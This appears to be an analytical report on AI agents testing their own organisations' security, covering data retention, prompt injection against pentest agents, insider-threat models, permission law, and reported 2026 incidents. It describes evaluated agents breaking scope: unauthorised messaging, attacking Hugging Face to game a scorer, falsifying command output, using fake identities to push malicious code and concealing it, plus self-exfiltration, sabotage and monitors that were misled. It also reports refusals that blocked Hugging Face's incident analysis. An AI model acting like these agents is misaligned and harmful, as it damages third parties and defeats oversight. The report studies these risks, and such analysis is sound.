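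The data's location also affects which country's laws apply. OpenAI can store a British customer's content in Britain but doesn't offer to run the model there, so a British institute's code may still pass through computers abroad. Buying a model through a cloud company can limit how many companies hold the data. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, any retained text stays with Amazon. AISI's platform already runs on Amazon's cloud, so with Bedrock no additional company would hold its data. AISI doesn't say which route it took.

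Customers can't fully check any of these promises, although Anthropic offers eligible organisations their own encryption keys and a record of staff access. A provider that keeps its promises can still lose data. The NCSC warned in early guidance on public chatbots that outsiders might hack or leak stored queries. Anthropic says Cathedral's intrusion into its systems didn't reach customers' conversations, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests the company's strongest defences protect them.

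### Could the text end up in a later model?

A model can sometimes reproduce parts of documents it was trained on, so training on an institute's confidential documents could reveal its secrets to outsiders. Training could also spoil a test even if nobody stole it, because a model trained on the answer key would score well by remembering the answers.

The terms for business customers are clear. OpenAI says it hasn't trained on text sent through its programming interface since March 2023 unless the customer opted in, and Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. The NCSC's early guidance assumed that providers of public chatbots would almost certainly use people's queries to develop their services. The larger risk is therefore that an engineer pastes a settings file into a personal account, which has different terms.

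These contracts don't cover a developer that tests itself. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trains on the records of its own agents' security work. Such records would be attractive training material because they contain long, difficult tasks whose results a computer can check. Training on them would also teach a future model how OpenAI's internal systems fit together. A developer can prevent this by keeping the records out of its training data, and it would be useful if OpenAI said that it does.

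### The agent's notes and the list of findings

An agent on a long task needs notes. OpenAI's agents keep theirs in shared context files, which remain after each test environment is gone. The next agent can use these notes to avoid repeating work, and anyone who stole them would save just as much work.

If the provider also hosts the agent, the notes may be on the provider's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep records of their hosted agents until the customer deletes them. Neither offers zero retention for these records, although Anthropic makes an exception when the customer hosts the agent. Anthropic doesn't block most features that zero retention doesn't cover, so a tester could use one by mistake. For example, if a tester turns on Anthropic's hosted service for running code, Anthropic may keep that data for up to 30 days. If Anthropic's compliance service captures records of Claude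 Code sessions on staff computers, it stores them for six years by default, unless zero retention applies.

The list of confirmed weaknesses is probably the most dangerous document that a self-test produces. It would save an intruder only a little money, since one model found AISI's five-step attack for under £150. It would help more with avoiding detection, because an intruder with the agent's report could skip the failed attempts that might set off an alarm and go straight to the step that works.

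OpenAI keeps its findings in one shared backlog and suggests that other companies connect their agents to commercial tools such as Jira and ServiceNow. This is a sensible way to get problems fixed, but it may also help intruders. Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, and an intruder who used the same kind of route at a company with a Defense Factory might find its list of findings. No one has reported a theft of this kind. An organisation can reduce the risk by keeping attack details on a system that few staff can open and putting only a reference number in the ordinary tracker.

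### When the provider is the company under evaluation

An evaluator may have to buy its testing model from a company whose models it judges. AISI doesn't say which company's coding agent read its private code, or what data-retention terms applied. It may well have negotiated better terms than the public ones. The concern is based on developers' incentives, since nobody has reported that a developer misused an evaluator's data.

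A developer could use knowledge of an evaluator's weaknesses to reach its rivals' confidential material, or knowledge of the tests to train a model to pass them. An evaluator that tests a hosted model already sends the questions to the developer's servers each time it runs the test, which reduces what the developer would gain from learning the questions another way. But the developer doesn't normally get the answer key, the grading code or other companies' results, and an agent that searches the evaluator's repositories might read all of them.

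Deliberate spying seems unlikely, because a developer caught doing it would lose the trust of governments and business customers for a modest gain. A legitimate review is the more realistic problem. For example, an institute's agent attempts an attack, an automated filter flags the text, and an approved reviewer at the company under evaluation reads it to check for misuse. That reviewer has then seen how to break into the institute, even though everyone followed the rules.

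The evaluator has also made promises to the developers whose material it holds. AISI, for example, has held prototypes of OpenAI's unreleased safeguards. If Claude read a folder containing material like that, a copy could stay on Anthropic's servers for 30 days without OpenAI's agreement. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to addressing this problem than any other official advice. It warns that a hosted AI service may send source code and intellectual property to the vendor, and advises organisations to consider their contractual obligations before using one. An evaluator should probably get each developer's written consent before giving another company's model access to that developer's files.

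OpenAI also decides who may use its security models and which customers keep zero data retention. If an institute relies on those models for its own defence, the power to withhold either gives OpenAI leverage over the institute, even if OpenAI never mentions it.

The British government has so far avoided most of these difficulties by starting with public code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre plans to include closed code in its next phase and will have to deal with them then.

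### Showing the model less

The obvious first protection is to run the test on a staging copy without real data. This keeps researchers' results and confidential files from the agent and from anyone who later reads its records. But the agent can still see weaknesses that the live platform shares, so a provider that kept the text of AISI's test would have had a description of how to get at the real data, even without the data itself.

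An organisation could also divide its systems between several companies' models so that no provider sees the whole, but this makes the test worse. Suppose that an attack combines five flaws, as AISI's did, and that each flaw is equally likely to be in either half of a divided system. The chance that all five are in the same half is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, neither model sees all five flaws. Engineers could reduce this problem by keeping connected parts together, but the attacks missed because of the division would still be the long, unintuitive ones that routine review also misses.

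AISI did the reverse and used several models to compare their results. That finds more, and may also show the system to more companies.

Having several suppliers is more useful for avoiding conflicts of interest. An institute could use one developer's model on systems that hold nothing about that developer or its rivals, and another developer's model on other systems. This requires good records of what each system stores, which research platforms often lack.

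### Hugging Face's choice of model

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need to trust a provider with its text. Hugging Face did this in July 2026, after the break-in by OpenAI's models. Its staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

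Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company doesn't present this as an argument against safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It advises choosing and vetting a model you can run yourself before you need it.

Hugging Face reported a second benefit, that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's environment. This can be true only of the work with GLM-5.2, because a request that a provider blocks has already reached the provider. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials anyway, which would have made any copies useless.

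The case shows that an open-weight model was good enough for an urgent and difficult job. It is weaker evidence of how much capability Hugging Face gave up, because nobody has published a comparison with a closed model on the same log. Reconstructing an attack from a log is also probably easier than finding a new one.

The British government's exercise and AISI's suggest that an institute loses little by using a good open-weight model if it only wants its code read, but loses more if the model has to combine flaws. The second loss has shrunk since the summer. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on some of AISI's ranges, so it is probably at least as good as whichever model found the five-step attack. An institute that refuses to send its code to anyone can now run a test about as strong as AISI's was if it has the computers, as evaluators often do because they host models for research.

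The two kinds of model also work well in sequence. The institute can run the open-weight model first and fix the weaknesses it finds, then use a closed model to look for the rest. The closed model's provider then sees a system with fewer unfixed weaknesses.

Since July, developers have made it easier for defenders to get past refusals. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which now covers incident response for approved teams. Approval would probably have helped with the blocked requests, but it alone wouldn't have kept the log private. AI developers can test themselves with their strongest models and keep the results confidential, because they run those models on their own machines.

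### When the target attacks the agent

Retention terms offer no protection if an outsider takes over the agent. An agent acts on what it reads, so someone who controls part of that text may be able to steer it. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined what a hostile target could do to testers using 12 popular open-source agents for penetration testing. With 10 of them, the target could reach beyond the agent's working environment to the tester's own machine, and with eight it could run anything there. Using a frontier model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, didn't prevent the manipulation.

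The team, most of whom work at the security firm Cracken, tested the agents largely as shipped, with no person approving each action. Three of the 12 agents had no sandbox. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to AISI's supervised sessions or OpenAI's isolated environments. The team found no reliable way to reach the tester's machine through Artemis, apparently the same agent that came second in the Stanford-led study.

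In self-testing, the owner controls the target but didn't write all the text in it. An evaluator's platform contains a lot of text from elsewhere, including untrusted code and the output of the models it tests. OpenAI's agents similarly work through existing vulnerability reports, and at most companies some of those come from strangers. Any of this text could contain instructions meant for an agent. If the agent followed them, it could send out everything it had read.

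Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the system as if the model were already hostile, because they don't expect anyone to make models immune to manipulation. Testers should keep secrets out of the environment where the agent runs its commands, limit its outgoing connections to approved addresses, and enforce these limits where the agent can't change them. This design also limits the damage an agent can do if it goes wrong without any attacker.

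They also advise testers to treat everything in that environment as public. A self-test can't meet that standard, because the agent needs the source code and the map to find anything. The limits on outgoing connections therefore matter more here than in an ordinary penetration test, and the organisation should test them before it lets the agent read anything.

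## Could the model that does the testing become an insider threat?

An agent can also do harm when no outsider is steering it. The worry about self-testing is that a frontier model is good enough at hacking to do serious damage, and the test puts it inside or right next to the systems that hold model weights or answer keys. It may do things its operators never asked for, and staff may not notice until it is too late.

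After Zero Energy and the classified systems, few people would dispute that the models are capable enough, and a self-test requires giving them access. The argument therefore depends on how often models exceed their instructions and how soon anyone notices. Some evidence on both emerged between 21 July and 4 August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under evaluation had acted against real organisations.

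### Recklessness, sabotage and self-exfiltration

A reckless agent pursues the task its operators set without regard for the harm it causes. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026), presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

Unlike a reckless agent, a saboteur works towards a result its operators would reject and hides what it is doing. In a self-test, it might leave a serious weakness out of its report or introduce a new one while writing a fix. Either kind of agent might copy its own weights elsewhere (self-exfiltration), the reckless one to get more computing power for its task and the saboteur to get away from the people who could switch it off.

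METR (2026) grades incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and one for how deceptive it was. Separate scales are useful because an agent can go far beyond what its user intended without hiding anything. Clear boundaries and ordinary alarms should deal with many such agents, but they would be less effective against an agent that behaved well whenever it expected to be watched.

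The risk from self-exfiltration depends on who runs the test. When an evaluator tests its own platform with a closed model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, so breaking into the platform brings the model no closer to them. Escape is unnecessary for an open-weight model, since anyone can already download it. But when a developer tests its own systems with its own model, the model may be looking for a way into the servers that hold its weights. Self-exfiltration is therefore mainly a concern for developers, though any organisation that tests itself has to worry about the model acting recklessly.

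### OpenAI, May to July 2026

The incident at OpenAI is the clearest case of models attacking the organisation that ran them. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents, which it had no permission to contact |
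| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet from an environment that should have had no access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over an internal service |
| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents puts that service out of action |
| 8 July | Staff finish rebuilding the service, and agents regain internet access the same day |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
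| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster; an alert starts the investigation that uncovers the rest |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in |

The alert that led OpenAI to the full story came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not receive this information in a form that made its importance clear. They treated the outage as a security fault, had it repaired, and let the evaluations resume. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

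The staff who saw the agents' behaviour and the staff who repaired the service each had part of the information. A company can therefore have good security staff, see the warning signs and still lose eight weeks.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found in about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had already cheated to get the answers and feared that the scorer would disqualify them.

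OpenAI says its version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were guarding against, so their attack on another company did not raise their score.

That looks much more like recklessness than a plan to harm OpenAI. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But they worked hard to deceive the scorer, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained command results that an agent had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators saw were easy to spot and seem to have been trials. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, so it can't show what the agents were doing in May and June or in the last days before the alert.

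The agents were also bad at judging who could give them permission. One stopped because it recognised that an action against Hugging Face would be unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Any self-test that runs many agents together, as OpenAI's do, has to account for the risk that one agent will persuade another to disregard its instructions.

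### What the reduced safeguards changed

OpenAI had run these evaluations without many of the protections that its customers' models have. Afterwards it built a test to measure a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

This is good news for ChatGPT users but less reassuring for a self-test, because testers often remove the normal set-up to stop the model from refusing. OpenAI also gives the ratio without the two rates behind it. A fall from 20% to 0.2%, for example, would be welcome, but one run in 500 would still go wrong, and a company with thousands of agents would quickly reach 500 runs.

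OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, and a monitor usually does best on the case its designers have just studied.

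### Anthropic's search of its records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the access.

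All three incidents happened in evaluation environments supplied by Irregular. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so it could reach the internet without breaking out. Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself elsewhere or deliberately trying to escape.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

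In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to a badly configured test, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but in September it concluded that the models had been too ready to believe this. Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints of this, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but generally carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

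Another model did stop by itself once it realised its target was real. Anthropic had treated this as an encouraging sign, but when researchers reran the episode, the model continued the attack on most attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Something similar could happen in self-testing. An organisation that uses a staging copy truthfully tells the agent that nothing in it is real. If a misconfiguration connects the copy to the live platform, the agent is quite likely to find it, because finding misconfigurations is its job. It might then continue into the live platform, assuming that the platform is also part of the copy.

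In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 episode, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is hard to interpret. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. Anthropic leans towards better training as the explanation, but the models may instead have become better at recognising a test.

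### Open internet access at AISI

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. It found that in ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. When someone challenged it in public, it also edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

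This behaviour is hard to explain as recklessness alone. The model was still trying to finish its task, and AISI found no sign of any other goal. But it deceived people to finish it, without being told to, and hid what it had done when it met resistance. An agent willing to mislead a stranger about its code might also mislead an engineer about the scope of its testing.

No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, which is somewhat reassuring for evaluators. But these agents had the open internet to explore, so they had less reason to attack their host. OpenAI's agents, which started in environments that were supposed to be closed, compromised OpenAI first.

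Bad training can also produce a model that attacks its host. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could win by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked internal systems and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations. The result is more worrying because the tasks were real ones that Anthropic had flagged as flawed, rather than ones invented for the experiment.

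### Tasks that have no solution

Agents at all three organisations tended to go outside their permitted scope when they were stuck. At OpenAI, the evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, an error in the prompt led some agents to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope, but others misbehaved even with correct instructions. Several of Anthropic's incidents began when Claude could not reach its intended target.

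This is a problem for self-testing because an agent can't complete the task of breaking into a well-defended system. The better an institute's security, the longer its agent will spend failing, and the more it will have to gain from going outside the permitted scope of the test. AISI's agents found a way in during the July sprint, so the sprint offers little evidence about how they would have behaved if the platform's defences had kept them out. A second round of testing, after the repairs, might be riskier than the first.

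OpenAI is trying to reduce the problem by rewarding models in training for recognising an impossible task and stopping. It is too early to say how well this works. Asking the model to avoid harm may not be enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

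### Why "2 in 100,000" doesn't carry over

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 2 in 100,000, or about 4 in 100,000 if we count affected runs instead of incidents. Someone who wanted to reassure a board of directors could present either figure as the chance that a self-test will go wrong.

AISI's figures, from the same summer and partly from the same model, show how misleading that would be. Ten runs out of 122 is about 1,900 times the rate per run in Anthropic's review. The table shows what each rate would imply for a self-test of 20 runs, on the assumption that one run doesn't affect the next. (At AISI it sometimes did, because agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online.)

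| Source of the rate | Runs that went out of bounds | Rate | Chance of at least one in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% | 0.09% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 44% |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 82% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% | 99% |

The gap probably comes mainly from what each organisation counted. Anthropic included every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but doesn't say how many had an open connection or how often Claude got stuck. Getting stuck matters because a model that can solve its task within the rules doesn't need to look for a way around them. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had both an open connection and a task that Claude couldn't finish, the rate among those would be 0.6%, about 140 times the rate for the whole set. A wider count can also make the danger look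 negligible, since four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one in 100 million.

A self-test deliberately creates the conditions that were rare in Anthropic's collection. The agent has access, fewer safeguards than usual and an instruction to attack, which it may not be able to carry out if the defences are good.

Anthropic ran its evaluations on dedicated infrastructure, separate from its sensitive systems, so Claude could not have stolen its weights without first getting into another part of the company's systems. Finding no self-exfiltration in these 141,006 runs is therefore weak evidence about an agent that starts close to the weights.

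AISI's 8% is no better as a forecast, because its agents had access to the whole internet, some had faulty instructions, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. A careful self-test would avoid all three problems. The agent's assignment in a self-test is also to break into the host's systems, so the same action would count as success. Misbehaviour would mean something narrower, such as reading files outside the agreed scope, disabling a monitor, or using a newly found route for its own purposes. Nobody has published a rate for that, and it can't be worked out from these two rates.

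### Anthropic's threat model

In April, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic set out its own version of the insider-threat argument in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Mythos Preview. The update considers how a model with powerful access inside an organisation might use that access to exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so it covers recklessness as well as sabotage. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

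Anthropic examined six routes to such harm. A model could do deliberately poor work on safety research, either a little on every project or only on chosen ones. It could hide backdoors in code for future models to exploit, or poison the data used to train them. It could copy its weights to outside computers and run itself there. Or it could keep an unauthorised copy of itself running on the company's own computers.

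A self-test is most relevant to the two routes in which a model runs without permission, inside the company or outside it. In both, the model needs to know where the weights are, which controls protect them and where those controls fail, and a thorough test produces that knowledge. The backdoor route is also relevant if the agent writes the fixes, as Codex does at OpenAI.

For any of this to happen, the model has to try and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic assessed these two conditions separately. It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own, although it had seen the model take unwanted actions to finish difficult tasks. But Mythos Preview could already take most of the actions involved, so Anthropic wrote that it couldn't rely on limited access to rule out any of the six routes. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

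By August the rating for this kind of risk had risen to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). To justify that rating, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies heavily on the claims that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards, and considered it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have that kind of misalignment.

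METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also concluded that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing.

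If METR is right, the reassurance will not last long, because organisations want the strongest available model for a self-test and the strongest models have improved since July. A dangerous insider must be able to stay hidden for a long time as well as break into systems, and AISI's better alarm system easily detected its agent's more aggressive behaviour. The ability to avoid detection matters most, but it has the least public evidence because none of the tests on the simulated networks described earlier measured it.

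### Models that already work inside these companies

A good reply to these concerns is that AI companies already use these models internally. Anthropic used Mythos Preview as an autonomous agent in research, model training and security before anyone outside the company had access to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and The Decoder reported that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. An agent that writes code in a company's main repository every day already has many chances to do harm, so it is not clear why a two-week security test would add much risk.

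One reason it might is that the test gives the model an offensive goal. Anthropic says hacking evaluations are unusually likely to produce this sort of behaviour, because they favour persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles. The goal also makes monitoring harder. Security staff have a reason to stop a coding agent that starts probing access controls, but a testing agent does this all day. Staff who expect alarms during a test may stop looking closely at each one, so they could miss the agent straying beyond its scope.

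Reduced safeguards also matter, as OpenAI's 100-fold difference suggests. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely, and that the controls it uses for autonomous coding would have blocked two. Ordinary coding agents have protections like these, but a testing agent may have to work without some of them, because a filter that blocks attacks also blocks the test.

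The test also leaves the agent with a list of weaknesses confirmed to be exploitable, which it had permission to look for. A coding agent that went wrong would have to find its own way to anything valuable and might set off an alarm while looking.

These differences raise the risk of each run, but an organisation has far fewer testing runs than coding sessions. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two effects can offset each other.

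| | Ordinary coding | Small self-test | Continuous self-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per month | 1,000,000 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Chance that the agent tries something harmful | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that it succeeds | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected successes per month | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

A testing run in this example is 1,000 times as dangerous as a coding session, because the agent is 100 times as likely to try something harmful and ten times as likely to succeed. But the small test adds only 2% to the company's monthly risk. Continuous testing by thousands of agents, which is closer to what OpenAI now does, would multiply that risk by six.

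So the reply is fairly strong for a developer that runs an occasional, limited test, provided the test's target isn't much more valuable than what the developer's coding agents can reach. It is weak for a developer with a permanent force of attacking agents. It is also weaker for an evaluator whose agents mostly work in sandboxes and seldom touch its core systems, because the self-test might be the first time a frontier model could reach the answer keys.

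The presence of coding agents is another reason to test, because they could also exploit any weakness that a testing agent could, until someone finds and fixes it. Anthropic seems to take this view. It has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. After the summer's incidents, it asked outside evaluators to have each model try to escape its sandbox before an evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access. METR has included an attack on its own infrastructure among the open-ended tasks it sets agents.

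### When the model finds nothing

Engineers can check a weakness that the model reports by reproducing it, but they can't check a report of no weaknesses this way. Such a report could mean that the system is secure, that the model missed something, or that the model sabotaged the test.

The possibility of sabotage makes a clean report weaker evidence that a platform is secure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has a 60% chance of containing a serious weakness, and that an honest model would find such a weakness 80% of the time. If the model reports no serious weakness, there is still a 23% chance that one exists. If there is also a 10% chance that the model is withholding whatever it finds, that figure rises to 30%.

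Most of the remaining doubt comes from ordinary failure to find things, which would apply equally to a human tester. But the extra seven points matter more than their size suggests, because a model that withheld weaknesses on purpose would presumably keep the ones it could use, whereas those it missed by accident could be anywhere. A clean report is therefore moderately good news if the model is trustworthy, but a report from an untrusted model gives the least assurance about the weaknesses that the organisation should fear most.

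No published self-test has shown a model withholding a finding. But there is good evidence that a model's account of its own conduct is unreliable. Anthropic first based its explanation of its incidents on what Claude said it believed, and later regretted making such strong claims on that basis. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it no outside observer would see the answer.

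Reading the model's reasoning helps, but models don't write down everything that influences them, and training can make the problem worse. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of runs. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

A model that reviews another model's transcripts can be misled by the arguments in them. When Anthropic replayed its incidents to a new set of monitors that review transcripts after the event, they caught the others but missed Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had argued so persuasively that it was in a simulation that the monitor concluded no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, caught this behaviour reliably. AISI (2026) considers it safer to build environments that prevent harm whether or not the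 model behaves as expected. That is harder when the model's task is to break the environment's own defences.

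## Who should give permission, set the limits and check the results?

Anthropic had made a standing offer to outside researchers, and Cathedral, a startup only a few months old, took it up by having its AI agents try to break in. Anthropic did not choose the day or which of its systems they would attack, so it learned the real scope of the penetration test only after the test had begun.

### The uninvited test

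The two companies broadly agree on what the agents reached. According to 凤凰网, the business systems the agents entered held contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts, as well as meeting records, pay details and staff chats. Anthropic's word "limited" is a little less comforting because some of the exposed information belonged to people who had no part in the bug bounty.

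Cathedral and Anthropic disagree more about what the episode means. Cathedral's draft report called it a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software had been enough to endanger one of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic said this overstated the danger to national security. Each had an interest in its own interpretation. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and investors already valued it at $1.4 billion, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). At least three federal agencies were customers. An unnamed Trump official told the *Washington Post* that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind.

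The only account of how the intrusion was detected comes from Anthropic. It says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it "shut off their access the same day". That could mean the day of the first alert, in which case the alerts led Anthropic to end the intrusion, or the day of Cathedral's report, in which case Anthropic needed the intruder to explain what the monitoring had flagged. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses. It told federal officials, and switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a repair.

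Anthropic and Cathedral still disagree about whether Cathedral kept to the bounty's rules. Cathedral says it took as little data as possible, but this does not address Anthropic's charge that it left some of its agents' activity out of its report. A complete log of the agents' commands, stored where neither the agents nor Cathedral could edit it, would probably settle this charge. Agents can produce such a log far more easily than people can, so the rules of a bounty for AI-run testing could reasonably require one.

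Anthropic's published rules already require testers to create any accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty, and to attach their HackerOne name. This helps staff tell researchers from criminals, but it also makes a test of the alarms easier than a real attack, since a criminal wouldn't supply a name.

### What an invitation changes

OpenAI responded by inviting Cathedral to join the sprint it announced on 2 November. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, said in OpenAI's announcement that his firm would test fixes as well as look for weaknesses.

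An invited tester can ask whether an unusual setting is deliberate, and can stop when an agent finds private information such as someone's salary. The host can share source code, which should make the search more thorough, and can change the scope partway through if something unexpected turns up. The largest gain may be in testing the fixes. A bounty hunter normally leaves after sending a report, but an invited tester can stay to check the repairs. OpenAI's account of its sprint showed how easily a repair can look finished before every machine is running it.

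But an invitation gives security staff warning. If they know that friendly agents are active, they will treat alarms differently, so the sprint will reveal less about detection than Cathedral's October intrusion did. Penetration testers usually deal with this by telling only a few senior people about the test, which OpenAI could still do for part of the exercise.

It also makes the tester less independent. Kliger praised OpenAI for "setting an important example" before the sprint had begun. That isn't improper for a supplier, but an outsider assessing OpenAI's security should treat Cathedral as a contractor. Cathedral's results would be much stronger evidence if it could publish them without OpenAI's approval.

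Four days later OpenAI announced a second partner, Hacktron. It will examine the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Cathedral had used a similar route at Anthropic, so the choice of target looks sensible.

OpenAI is also keeping its bug bounty open to outside researchers. It raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, as Ticong reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026). That would pay for several hundred attempts at the price of AISI's five-step attack. A researcher with a good agent can therefore afford many failed attempts, and companies that offer large bounties should expect many more attacks run by AI agents under rules they wrote for people.

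### What the law asks about permission

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. A police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money, which his department forbade, but he had not exceeded his access because he was entitled to use the database. The test was whether he could access that part of the system at all, and the Court left open whether a written policy alone can bar access.

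A bug bounty is a written policy in which a company usually names the systems that researchers may attack and promises not to sue those who follow the rules. A researcher who breaks a minor reporting rule may lose the reward but has probably committed no crime. Researchers have no permission to attack systems that the bounty excludes. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which helps honest researchers but doesn't stop a company from bringing a civil claim.

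Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is in some ways stricter. Access is unauthorised unless the person has consent from whoever is entitled to control access to the program or data. As originally passed, the Act had no general defence for good-faith research, though it does require that the person knew the access was unauthorised.

Under both laws, the owner of a system can permit an attack on that system but not on anyone else's, so an ordinary self-test is easy to authorise. Cathedral's case was less straightforward. Anthropic could invite researchers to attack Anthropic, but the weaknesses they used were in software that other companies made and sold. If the supplier also ran that software on its own servers, Anthropic's consent might not have been enough.

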